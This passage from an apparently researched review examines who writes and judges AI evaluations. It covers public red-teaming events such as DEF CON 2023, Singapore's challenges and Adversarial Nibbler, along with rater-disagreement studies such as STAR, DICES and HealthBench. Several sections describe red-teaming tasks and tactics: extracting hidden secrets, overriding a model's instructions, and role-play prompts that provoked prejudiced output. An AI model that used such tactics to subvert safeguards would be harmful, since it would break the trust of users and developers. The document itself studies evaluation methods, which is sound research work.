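The contributors are equally careful in every row, but at 98% reviewers would have to discard almost three-quarters of the questions they receive, and those questions would be the hardest to check.

HLE may already be in a similar position. The calculation from Zhai and colleagues' scores suggests that a quarter of its questions are faulty. If Fable 5 gets 20% of those right, about what the best model in their results managed before the corrections, then nearly half of the questions it still gets wrong are faulty. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure for text-only questions to the whole exam, but it is a good reason to check the remaining failures before treating them as limits of the model.

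A contributor now needs to know something the models can't work out and be able to prove it to a reviewer. In 2024 a good graduate student could often do that in her own field. The people best placed to do it today are researchers with unpublished results, which HLE accepted, but they give something up by revealing those results in a test. Models may soon be able to work out even results like these. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A large prize might still attract a few leading specialists, but it can't increase the number of people able to write such questions.

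Models will probably keep failing questions about obscure facts for longer than they keep failing difficult problems. Someone who knows an unrecorded village custom can still write a question that no model can answer, though almost no reviewer could check it.

The pharmacist's question is easy for a good model, but a hospital would still want to run it on every new chatbot, including the small, cheap ones. A chatbot that wrongly tells patients to take two tablets could hurt someone. Organizers who accept only questions that the best models fail will never collect a test like hers, however much they pay.

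## Who came to public red-teaming events, and what they reported

Public red-teaming events have much lower requirements for contributors than Humanity's Last Exam did. Visitors don't need a degree or have to write an answer key, and within an hour they may find a failure that counts. They write the prompts but usually not the rule for judging success, so these events are evidence about people who write roughly half of a test item.

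### Who came

The best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Its organizers were AI Village, which runs part of the conference; the nonprofit Humane Intelligence; and SeedAI, which campaigns for wider access to AI. About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened, according to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, and 2,244 took part over two and a half days. SeedAI had recruited 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of the participants, and paid for their flights. The slides give no ages, genders or occupations for anyone else. The organizers' later summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), calls all 2,244 "hackers", which is a reasonable guess given the conference, though no published count supports it.

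A year later, the US standards agency NIST opened the pilot of its program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) much more widely. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join the online red-teaming exercise. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled. But the organizers specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals, data scientists, ethicists, lawyers, software engineers and policymakers, so people outside those fields were less likely to hear about it. Kennedy and colleagues describe the 30 highest scorers, who formed the team for a later event, as coming from a broad range of backgrounds and disciplines, but they give no breakdown of those 30 or of the 457.

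Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wanted people who knew particular cultures. Partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped choose 54 participants for its November 2024 challenge. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes them as experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), written by two people connected with the Japanese delegation, adds that each country sent five red-teamers and one annotator to check their work. Japan's six came from two universities, a national center for language models, the country's AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association. This delegation seems to have had closer ties to AI than "cultural studies" suggests, although their employers don't establish what they studied. Another 308 people, from seven countries, joined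 an online version in December.

Adversarial Nibbler was an open online call for harmful pictures from image generators. Its organizers advertised on X and Kaggle and held hackathons at American universities such as Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. They targeted academics because the rewards were a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop. They did not collect demographic information, so *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) estimates where participants lived from visits to the website, though many visitors may never have typed a prompt. Of those visits, 57.5% came from North America, 21% from Asia, 13% from Europe, 7% from Latin America and almost none from Africa.

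The team then recruited in sub-Saharan Africa for a second round, with talks at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria and an event in Lagos. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that 83 of the 111 participants in that round came from 14 countries in the region. A larger project took a version of the same website to universities in Kano, Nigeria; Cape Coast, Ghana; and Mangalore and Phagwara, India. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students and their supervisors received an average of $120 to $150 each. This made them closer to paid workers than to visitors at an open event.

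In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute to run the largest recent competition by number of attempts. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes. Its headline statistics count attempts rather than people, so they don't show whether thousands of newcomers or a few dozen professionals made most of the attempts. Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, is the best recent example for information about participants. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) says it brought together more than 80 people from 14 countries, with backgrounds in AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. That event was by invitation, and IMDA doesn't give the number from each field.

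### From sign-up to accepted report

No organizer reports how many people saw an invitation and ignored it, though this is probably where events lose the most potential participants. Later losses are easier to trace, at least for some events.

| Event | People | Reports submitted | Reports accepted | Accepted per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 | 2,702 (42%) | 1.2 |
| Singapore 2024, in person | 45 red-teamers | 2,209 | 1,335 (60%) | 30 |
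| Singapore 2024, online | 308 | 3,104 | 1,887 (61%) | 6 |
| Adversarial Nibbler, first round | 214 | 1,518 | about 470 (31%) | 2.2 |

The DEF CON slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, which doesn't match their totals. The last two columns for Nibbler are calculated from the published ratings. The contest asked for a harmless-looking prompt that produced a harmful picture, and professional raters judged both. In only about 470 submissions, most raters called the prompt safe but did not call the picture safe.

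Of these events, only Nibbler's first round has a published count of people who tried the system but submitted nothing. Of the 214 people who entered at least one prompt, 88 (41%) submitted a picture. For ARIA, Kennedy and colleagues give the number of people who enrolled but not the number who submitted anything. DEF CON's average was 1.2 accepted reports per person, but the three winners had 58 between them, and many visitors must have had none.

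The requirements for a report also affect how many people finish one. For DEF CON's 2024 event, organizers replaced quick tasks with "flaw reports", which had to show that one particular model behaved differently from its documentation. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from the Georgetown University research center CSET, calls that event less flashy and more procedural. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants produced 200 reports, or 0.4 each, compared with 2.8 submissions each the year before. Participants earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available, so the prize money did not run out.

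The in-person red-teamers in Singapore produced five times as many accepted reports per person in one morning as the online participants did in twelve days. They had been selected, had trained for a day, and competed for their countries in one room. Someone taking part from home may lose interest after a couple of attempts. The figures can't show how much of the difference came from selection and how much from the setting, but they suggest that "308 participants" and "45 participants" describe quite different amounts of effort.

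A few people can also dominate an open website. One Nibbler participant tried about 7,161 prompts and submitted 566 pictures, or 37% of the first round. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, from Business Wire, reports that each session at DEF CON lasted 50 minutes. The top three people there together accounted for 2% of accepted reports. A time limit may frustrate the keenest contributors, but it stops one person's interests from dominating the results.

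### What the crowds reported

Tasks plainly about security drew 32% of the conversations at DEF CON, a hacker conference, according to the slides. Visitors could choose among 21 tasks, and five were plainly about security. These were extracting a hidden credit card number, gaining administrator rights at an invented company, obtaining bad security advice, and two kinds of trick for overriding a model's instructions. If visitors had chosen evenly among all the tasks, these five would have drawn 24% of the conversations.

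Nearly all of the excess comes from the credit card task, the most popular of the 21. Without it, the other four security tasks accounted for 22% of the remaining conversations, against 20% if visitors had chosen evenly among the tasks. The second most popular task was getting a model to do arithmetic wrong. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organizers says people could complete either task in a single message with any of the models. Visitors had 50 minutes and a scoreboard, so they may have chosen these tasks for easy points. Three tasks about demographic bias accounted for 10% of conversations, compared with 14% under an even choice, so visitors leaned slightly away from social harms.

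The accepted reports don't suggest a focus on security either, since they included faults that an accountant or a schoolteacher might have found. According to ITPro Today, graders accepted 76% of the submissions claiming a mathematical error, 61% of those claiming an invented place and 45% of those claiming false legal information.

In Singapore, almost every report was about stereotypes, because participants had been assigned to look for them. Before the event, the delegations discussed which kinds of stereotypes mattered in their own countries, starting from a list in an American bias test. India's participants asked for caste, which was not on the list. Vietnam's pointed out that prejudice there is often against the young, since people respect age. South Korea's prioritized physical appearance. During the testing, the Chinese delegation found models overcorrecting, such as by claiming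 without evidence that people in the countryside live better than people in big cities. American testers could have come across the same claim, but they might not have known it was wrong.

Groups of participants differed most clearly in what they reported about image generators. In Nibbler's first round, participants labeled 55% of their submissions as sexually explicit, 27% as stereotypes and 21% as violent, and some pictures had more than one label. Students in Ghana, Nigeria and India reported stereotypes most often and sexual content rarely. They reported images that replaced regional dishes with burgers, showed the goddess Saraswati holding a guitar instead of a veena, and showed an Indian flag as a couch cover. A student in Ghana asked for a surgeon from the Ewe people and got a white man operating on a sheep.

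That contrast is less certain than it looks, because one person submitted 566 of the pictures in the first Nibbler round. Quaye and colleagues don't report what kinds of harm those pictures showed. In the extreme case, where all of them were sexual and none showed stereotypes, sexual content would make up only about 27% of everyone else's submissions and stereotypes about 43%, reversing the order of the two categories. The main difference between an American-led crowd and students in three other countries could therefore be partly due to one contributor's choices.

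Rastogi and colleagues found the same problem when they compared the two collections. A large part of the Nibbler data resembled nothing in theirs, and most of it came from one submitter. A higher share of Nibbler prompts referred to a specific culture, 74% against 58%, but those references were disproportionately to art. The students wrote more about food, places, rituals and social customs.

Aroyo and Smith-Loud make a smaller but more direct comparison, between Nibbler's two rounds. After Nibbler recruited in Africa, prompts more often named ethnic groups such as Yoruba, Igbo and Ga, and some mixed English with local words. Only 127 of the 3,716 prompts, about 3%, used an African language. Some participants thought a picture of a cat's eye could be harmful because cats are locally associated with witchcraft. Few people elsewhere would have reported it, and a developer might reasonably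 decide not to act on it.

Whether such a report counts depends on who checks it. In Nibbler's first round, participants labeled 407 pictures as stereotypes. Five raters judged each picture. At least one rater applied that label to 150 pictures, but three or more applied it to only three. For sexual content, participants labeled 821 pictures, at least one rater labeled 828, and three or more raters labeled 769. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds affect what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Some of the 407 pictures may also have been weak examples. A developer who read only the majority judgments would conclude that the participants had found almost no stereotypes.

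DEF CON's organizers had a similar problem during a rehearsal at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. The organizer who wrote the recap could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that no single person should grade such an event.

### How much the organizers had already decided

The main rival explanation is that participants found what the organizers had asked them to find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and defined it in detail. Feffer and colleagues argue that the instructions organizers write determine the range of harms participants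 can find.

Put side by side, the events largely bear this out:

| Event | What organizers asked for | Reward | What participants mostly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 21 set tasks on false information, bias, privacy and security | Graphics cards for the top three | A mixture, with many arithmetic errors |
| Singapore 2024 | Five categories of cultural bias | Prizes for people and teams | Bias, spread fairly evenly over the categories |
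| Singapore 2026 | Secrets hidden in seven applications | Token prizes | Leaked secrets |
| Nibbler, first round | Four kinds of harmful picture, or "other" | Leaderboard, chance to publish | Sexual content |
| Ghana, Nigeria and India | The same form as Nibbler | Pay, and sometimes certificates or internet data | Stereotypes |

Singapore's two challenges come close to a natural experiment on how the assignment affects what participants report. The same agency ran both, recruited through institutes in many of the same countries, and tested both English and regional languages. In 2024 participants were asked to look for bias, and they reported it. In 2026 participants were asked to look for data leakage, and every one of them extracted at least one secret in each language. The groups differed somewhat, since the second included more countries and more people from cybersecurity, but anyone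 who noticed bias in 2026 would have earned no points for reporting it.

ARIA's assignments were just as specific. Participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a guide to films and television. With those assignments, even a group that included every occupation in the United States could have produced no reports about other problems, such as unfair hiring advice.

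DEF CON had separate tasks for false information about law, economics, politics, geography and citizens' rights, but none for medicine, the subject of the pharmacist's question about missed doses. Most of those tasks also required that graders could check the falsehood on Wikipedia. This is a sensible rule for a few graders facing thousands of submissions, but it excludes much of what a pharmacist, a tenant or a village elder knows. AI Village lists suitability "for the DEFCON crowd" and for teenagers among the design requirements, so any match between the crowd and the findings is partly a result of how the organizers chose the tasks.

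Scoring rules can change the results even when participants work from a fixed list of categories. In Singapore, a successful report earned three points if it took one prompt, two if it took two and one if it took three. IMDA found that 86.1% of the successes had taken a single prompt, and concluded that bias is easy to produce. But the scoring favored single-prompt successes, because IMDA wanted short prompts for a later benchmark. Teams also earned bonuses for covering at least four of the five categories. The final shares ranged from 26.1% for gender to 19.0% for socioeconomic bias, with 9.5% for challenges unique to a country. IMDA suggests that developers could use this breakdown to decide where to strengthen safeguards, but rewarding breadth would tend to produce an even spread whatever the models' weaknesses were.

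The rules for checking reports may also have affected the results. Participants had two hours for regional languages and two for English, but 69.4% of the successes were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English, but acknowledges that participants' language skills influenced the result. Yet the delegations from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore said afterward that harmful answers were easier to get in English. IMDA's staff graded the English reports, while an annotator from each country graded the reports in that country's language. If these were the delegations' own annotators, as the University of Tokyo's account implies, they were judging teammates who were competing for a prize. There is no sign that anyone cheated, but more lenient grading of the regional-language reports could explain part of the gap.

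The students in Ghana, Nigeria and India used the same form as Nibbler's participants, so the list of harms can't explain why their reports differed. Other differences could explain it. The students attended workshops and got feedback from supervisors throughout. The research team urged them to draw on their own lives and surroundings, and shared examples of original and repetitive prompts. Some of the image generators were also different. A group of students in Ohio with the same pay and coaching would have been a useful comparison.

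The differences among the four universities are more persuasive because students at all four had similar coaching. Students at both Indian universities wrote more about religion, while those in Ghana and Nigeria more often targeted race and ethnicity. The Indian students had fixed pay and weekly quotas, and the African students were paid per prompt, but this seems unlikely to explain why the African students wrote less about religion.

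Nigeria's reports stood out for how often they flagged hate and harassment, even compared with Ghana's, where the pay scheme was similar. Some of this difference may come from how people filled in the form. In Ghana, 21% of submissions included a written explanation under "other", compared with 0.3% in Nigeria. Perhaps Nigerian students or their supervisors preferred to fit every problem into one of the listed categories.

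The organizers' choices probably explain most of the variation between events. Who they recruited seems to matter more for what participants wrote within each category. A coach can tell a student to write about local customs, but the student has to know that people remove their sandals before entering a temple, or that a Boneshaker is a kind of Ghanaian truck, which one model drew as a bed. The evidence that a security crowd affected the results is weaker, because DEF CON's visitors spread their attempts across the available challenges about as evenly as a mixed crowd seeking easy points might have.

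### Why these results aren't failure rates

At DEF CON, graders accepted 76% of the mathematics submissions. Visitors submitted a conversation only when they believed they had made the model fail, so this figure measures how often graders agreed with them, not how often a chatbot gets a sum wrong. Across the whole event, visitors succeeded in 15% of all conversations, including those they didn't submit. That isn't a failure rate for ordinary use either, since everyone was trying to make the models fail.

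An estimate for ordinary users would require knowing how common each kind of request is and how often the chatbot fails on it. Yu and colleagues multiplied these two quantities in their review of safety benchmarks.

A red-teaming event changes both quantities. Visitors choose topics from a menu or because they expect a failure there, and then keep rewording the request. In an invented example, a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one ordinary conversation in 1,000, but each carefully chosen wording has a one-in-ten chance of producing it. Someone who tries 20 such wordings, with independent results, has an 88% chance of success. The chance would be the same for a second chatbot that is equally vulnerable to chosen wordings but fails ordinary users only once in 100,000 conversations, so counting successful attacks could not distinguish the two.

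IMDA told participants to write as well-meaning users and avoid hacking tricks, so that the test would be closer to ordinary use. This makes the examples more realistic, but the 1,335 successes still don't show how often bias occurs. Participants were searching for bias and earning points for finding it, and the report's totals leave out the conversations in which they found none. IMDA concludes that cultural bias is not uncommon in everyday use. The event shows that well-meaning wording can produce bias, but a sample of everyday conversations would be needed to show that it is "not uncommon". Elsewhere, IMDA more cautiously calls its findings "indicative signals".

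A list of failures is still useful for discovery, and if a harm is rare but very serious, a developer may want to fix a single verified fault without waiting to learn how often it occurs. The lack of a report at an event is much weaker evidence that a fault is absent. The models may be free of it, but the menu may have left it out, or nobody present may have known enough to recognize it.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that many exercises have become a hunt for clever "gotcha" results. They want teams to ask what could lead to failure under real conditions, including decisions made before anyone built the model. AI Village says AI companies found the results of its first two events hard to use at scale. Its *Generative Red Team 3* describes a third event in which participants look for faults in evaluations instead of in a model's answers.

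NIST designed ARIA to collect both kinds of evidence. The agency's account of the pilot, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes seven applications from five organizations and three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application does what its makers claim, and red teaming checks whether people can make it break the rules. The third level, field testing, examines what happens in regular use. NIST says field testing can help show how often an application helps or harms people, and which people it affects. For that purpose, the participants should resemble the application's users, including those who would not attend a hacker conference.

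## Comparisons of different authors and raters on the same task

At the public events, the participants and their instructions changed together, so it is hard to tell which shaped the reports. Researchers can separate the two by giving different people the same task. Only a few have done this with people who write tests. Many more have asked different people to judge the same answers, which is evidence about raters.

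### Different authors with the same instructions

The best comparison of authors is Google DeepMind's *STAR* study. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 225 people in the United States to red-team a chatbot, and paid them for their time so that nobody had a reason to rush. For each attack, a program wrote instructions that specified a rule for the chatbot to break, how aggressive the red-teamer should be, and a purpose to pretend to have, such as looking up facts. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group, such as Black women. The red-teamers chose the subject of the conversation and wrote the messages. Members of the target group were supposed to carry out half of the attacks concerning that group, and other people the rest.

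The study found no clear evidence that experience of prejudice makes people better at provoking it in a chatbot. Members of the group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of their attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders. When the researchers counted violations of any rule, members succeeded in 41% of attempts and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Members could still have a modest advantage that a study of this size would miss.

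However, the instructions assigned both the target and the harm, for example by telling someone to make a chatbot insult Black women. *STAR* therefore measures how well people carry out an assigned attack, and it can't show which groups or harms they would have chosen. Two people with the same success rate may also have provoked quite different insults.

Weidinger and colleagues then compared samples of their dialogues with samples from the 2023 DEF CON event, an earlier project at Anthropic, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged for bad chatbot behavior. A program sorted all the dialogues into 20 themes. The table shows the share of each sample that fell under each of five themes.

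| Theme | STAR | DEF CON | Anthropic | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 25% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Medical topics and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 1% | 1% | 21% | under 1% |
| Mathematics | under 1% | 9% | under 1% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |

*STAR*'s instructions asked for bias and medical harm, and its red-teamers produced far more of both. The participants, chatbots and dates also differed between the samples, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference. But the 20-fold difference in dialogues about gender and race bias is far larger than any difference *STAR* found between members and outsiders. None of the three exercises produced a mix close to what users flagged, which included many ordinary requests for advice.

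### How much wording alone can change

Feffer and colleagues isolated the effect of instructions by using AI models instead of people. They had a language model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm: physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy. The rewrites named each harm at three levels of detail, from "physical harm" to step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin, which gave 45 sets of instructions. An AI agent wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the responses.

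Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. More detail about the target sometimes lowered the success rate. On one well-guarded model, the rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broad wording to 5.3% with the most specific wording.

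Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). Starting from a success rate of 17%, an increase of that size would raise it to about 20% for the kind of harm and 21% for the model.

The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the kind of harm. Whether a set of instructions included examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, so another feature of those originals could explain the results. Using language models as the agents is a bigger limitation, because a model responds to small changes in a prompt, while a person may skim the instructions and do what worked last time. The effect on people could therefore be smaller, but it could also be larger, since people get bored and look for hints about what the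 organizers want.

Differences in instructions could therefore explain much of what looks like an effect of identity. The gaps between members and outsiders in *STAR* were three and six points, and changing one phrase in the agents' instructions moved their success rate by about three points. If two groups of red-teamers had worked from different instructions, nobody could safely attribute a gap of that size to who they were. Instructions can't easily supply the local knowledge that made the students in Ghana, Nigeria and India useful testers of image generators.

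### When the targets of a stereotype write the attacks

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. These universities are disparagingly called *jibangdae*, and many employers and acquaintances assume their graduates are less able. After 20 minutes of training, participants had 45 minutes to try to make ChatGPT or another chatbot produce prejudiced statements about people like themselves. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

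One participant worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in one area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play a parent gossiping with a friend after interviewing a *jibangdae* graduate. The chatbot added an insult he hadn't suggested, that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Someone who studied at a top university in Seoul might not have thought of this scene.

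Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group, so their study can't show that outsiders would have done worse. They also gave participants optional templates for attacks. The most popular method, which anyone could have used, was to tell the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and it succeeded in 26 of 37 attempts.

Participants also scored their own attempts. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes, with a correlation of 0.49, but they may have written better attacks or counted more of the replies as harmful. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same templates to graduates of Seoul's top universities and having a mixed panel judge all the replies without knowing whose prompts had produced them.

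The psychological harm is better documented. Participants' distress rose sharply between the start and end of the task (Cohen's d = 1.08, where 0.8 counts as large), and their negative feelings rose almost as much. Their regard for their group fell by a medium amount (0.47), while their regard for themselves did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though screening had excluded seven applicants who seemed at risk. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from seeing prejudice about their own group and how much from doing a task that would upset anyone.

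Organizers who recruit people to attack their own group therefore accept a measurable harm for a benefit that *STAR* looked for and didn't find. The benefit may still exist, because *STAR* counted successful attacks and would have missed a difference in what group members found.

### When people choose their own subjects

In *PRISM* (Kirk et al., 2024), the topics people discussed with language models varied with age and country, even though everyone had the same instructions. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds, and collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Older participants talked about elections and travel more often than those aged 18 to 24, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in most other regions. Nobody was assigned a specific topic, but the researchers asked participants to spend some conversations on values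 or controversial subjects. The participants were also chatting rather than writing tests, so the results are only indirect evidence that contributors' backgrounds affect what evaluations cover.

A larger collection comes from Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for research. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the company's HUMAINE project, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Prolific filled quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country, and weighted the results to match census figures. Participants chose their own topics. Health was the most common, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sports (8.8%), technology (8.1%) and cooking (7.6%). Only 2.4% were requests for technical assistance.

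On LMArena (now Arena), where visitors come on their own initiative, Jung and colleagues classed about 30% of prompts as programming and software. The two projects sorted conversations differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Prolific's participants were also paid for about 15 minutes of chat, and may have picked a pleasant subject instead of bringing a problem from work. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Health, which many open suites barely touch, was the most popular subject in the sample that came closest to the general public.

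### Different raters with the same answers

The red-teamers in *STAR* had similar success whether or not they belonged to the group they were attacking, but raters' judgments of the dialogues differed by group membership. Raters from the targeted group said that the chatbot had broken the rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, not a significant difference.

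The combined figures are less reliable. *STAR* gives 45% for members and 30% for outsiders in its text, but its tables put outsiders at 38% or 39%. Even the table figures are slightly too low to be an average of the separate rates for hate speech and stereotypes. Only 17% of the dialogues had both member and outsider raters, so the two groups mostly rated different dialogues.

The raters' explanations suggest that members and outsiders differed in what they objected to, not only in how strict they were. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot let a user's prejudiced remark pass, and were more inclined to give the chatbot credit for a disclaimer. If the two groups had written rubrics, each would probably have included points that the other left out.

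A nine-point gap is large enough that swapping all the raters would noticeably change the published failure rate, but group membership is a poor predictor of any one rater's verdict. Half of the members thought the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule, and outsiders were almost as divided. By the usual formula, membership accounts for less than 1% of the variation in individual verdicts. An organizer who recruits one person from the targeted group therefore can't count on getting the group's typical view.

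Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the *DICES Dataset* to study such differences. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, but they had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations. They removed 19 people for careless work, which left 104. Each of the 990 conversations in a second set received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

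The clearest difference in the smaller set was between the public and professionals. An in-house safety expert also judged each conversation and disagreed with the majority on 34% of them, which is the share of answers that would be reversed if the expert's labels replaced the crowd's as the answer key. In 30% of the conversations only the expert saw a safety problem, and in 4% only the majority did. The experts help write the rating guidelines, so they may have spotted violations that a newcomer would miss, and didn't necessarily care more about harm.

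Demographic differences were less clear. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some characteristics influence safety judgments more than others. They also found that the level of agreement within groups varies, though Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure and white raters by two others. A related paper, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), estimated effects for combinations of characteristics. For some rare combinations, the plausible range ran from a large effect in one direction to a large effect in the other, so the data can't be used to describe those raters.

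In *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries gave 16,299 ratings of 600 short texts, judging whether behavior was socially acceptable or whether a statement was hate speech. To see whose judgments existing labels resembled, the researchers correlated each group's ratings with the published labels and with the outputs of several models. Both agreed more with white, college-educated and younger people, and people in Western countries, than with others. Nonbinary people and non-native English speakers were among the groups with the lowest agreement. Because the volunteers found the study online, they may not have been typical of their countries, and were perhaps more educated and more comfortable in English. This would tend to make countries look more alike than they are.

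### When experts disagree

Physicians disagree about what a chatbot should say, even though medicine has textbooks and clinical guidelines. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, reports that these rubrics contain 48,562 separate criteria.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments in which 186 of these physicians decided whether a response met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If they had passed responses at random, at their overall rate of 77%, they would have disagreed in about 35%.

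The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, while the criterion explained 15.8%. Few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones barely changed the rate of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians disagreed less about cases in their own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

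Who the physician is may still matter, because the 2.4% reflects only differences in physicians' averages. A physician who insists on a referral whenever someone asks about heart medicine but is relaxed about rashes would have a normal-looking average. Her distinctive views would be part of the 81.8% of the variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains. That remainder also includes momentary lapses, which the analysis can't separate from real differences of opinion.

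Some of the disagreement came from the questions. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary context as when it was clear, but they were no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. This is consistent with the case of the pharmacist who had one drug in mind and never named it. Naming the drug might reduce disagreement among her colleagues more than choosing colleagues who think alike. However, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

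All these physicians were applying existing criteria. A study of how rubrics differ would need several physicians to write one independently for the same question. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting some criteria above others, and proposes generating rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. This would make the choices easier to check, but it would also move some of the judgment to the people who write the guidelines, which differ between countries.

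Even with identical criteria, organizers can disagree about how to combine them into a score. HealthBench lets points earned on some criteria make up for points missed on others, while *ClinConsensus* requires a response to satisfy enough criteria to reach a threshold. The response that earned 0.70 on the pharmacist's item would keep that score under HealthBench's approach but fail under a rule that required 80% of the available points.

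### The same raters at a later date

People's standards also change while their demographics stay the same. Arena's visitors compare two answers and can vote for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

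The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain this. People who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere. The study identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may have been several people in one household or office.

Yet the models' rankings stayed stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 points a month. Five months at that rate would produce a change as large as the gap between members and outsiders on hate speech in *STAR*. Most safety benchmarks score responses as pass or fail, which relies on a standard of acceptability that can shift. Choosing the better of two answers seems to depend less on that standard. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged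 models in every round of judging, so that organizers can measure the drift and subtract it.

### Arena's visitors and a quota sample

LMArena describes its voters as a global community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no figures. The French government runs a similar site. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that the site's volunteers tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and institutions reinforces this.

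HUMAINE's quotas were meant to avoid that bias. It ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first of 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. The same model had led Arena's leaderboard for much of 2025, so the two groups seem to have agreed about first place.

Leaderboards with different raters are more likely to disagree lower in the rankings, because HUMAINE's rankings varied with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one. A site with mostly young visitors would rank this model higher than a sample of all adults would.

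Some of these shifts are due to chance. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a few different votes could move one of them several places. Some groups are also small. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalyzed 15 of the HUMAINE models and had only 1,392 votes from the smallest ethnic group, or about 13 for each pair of models. The same paper found that groups within Arena's data also often have opposite preferences between two models.

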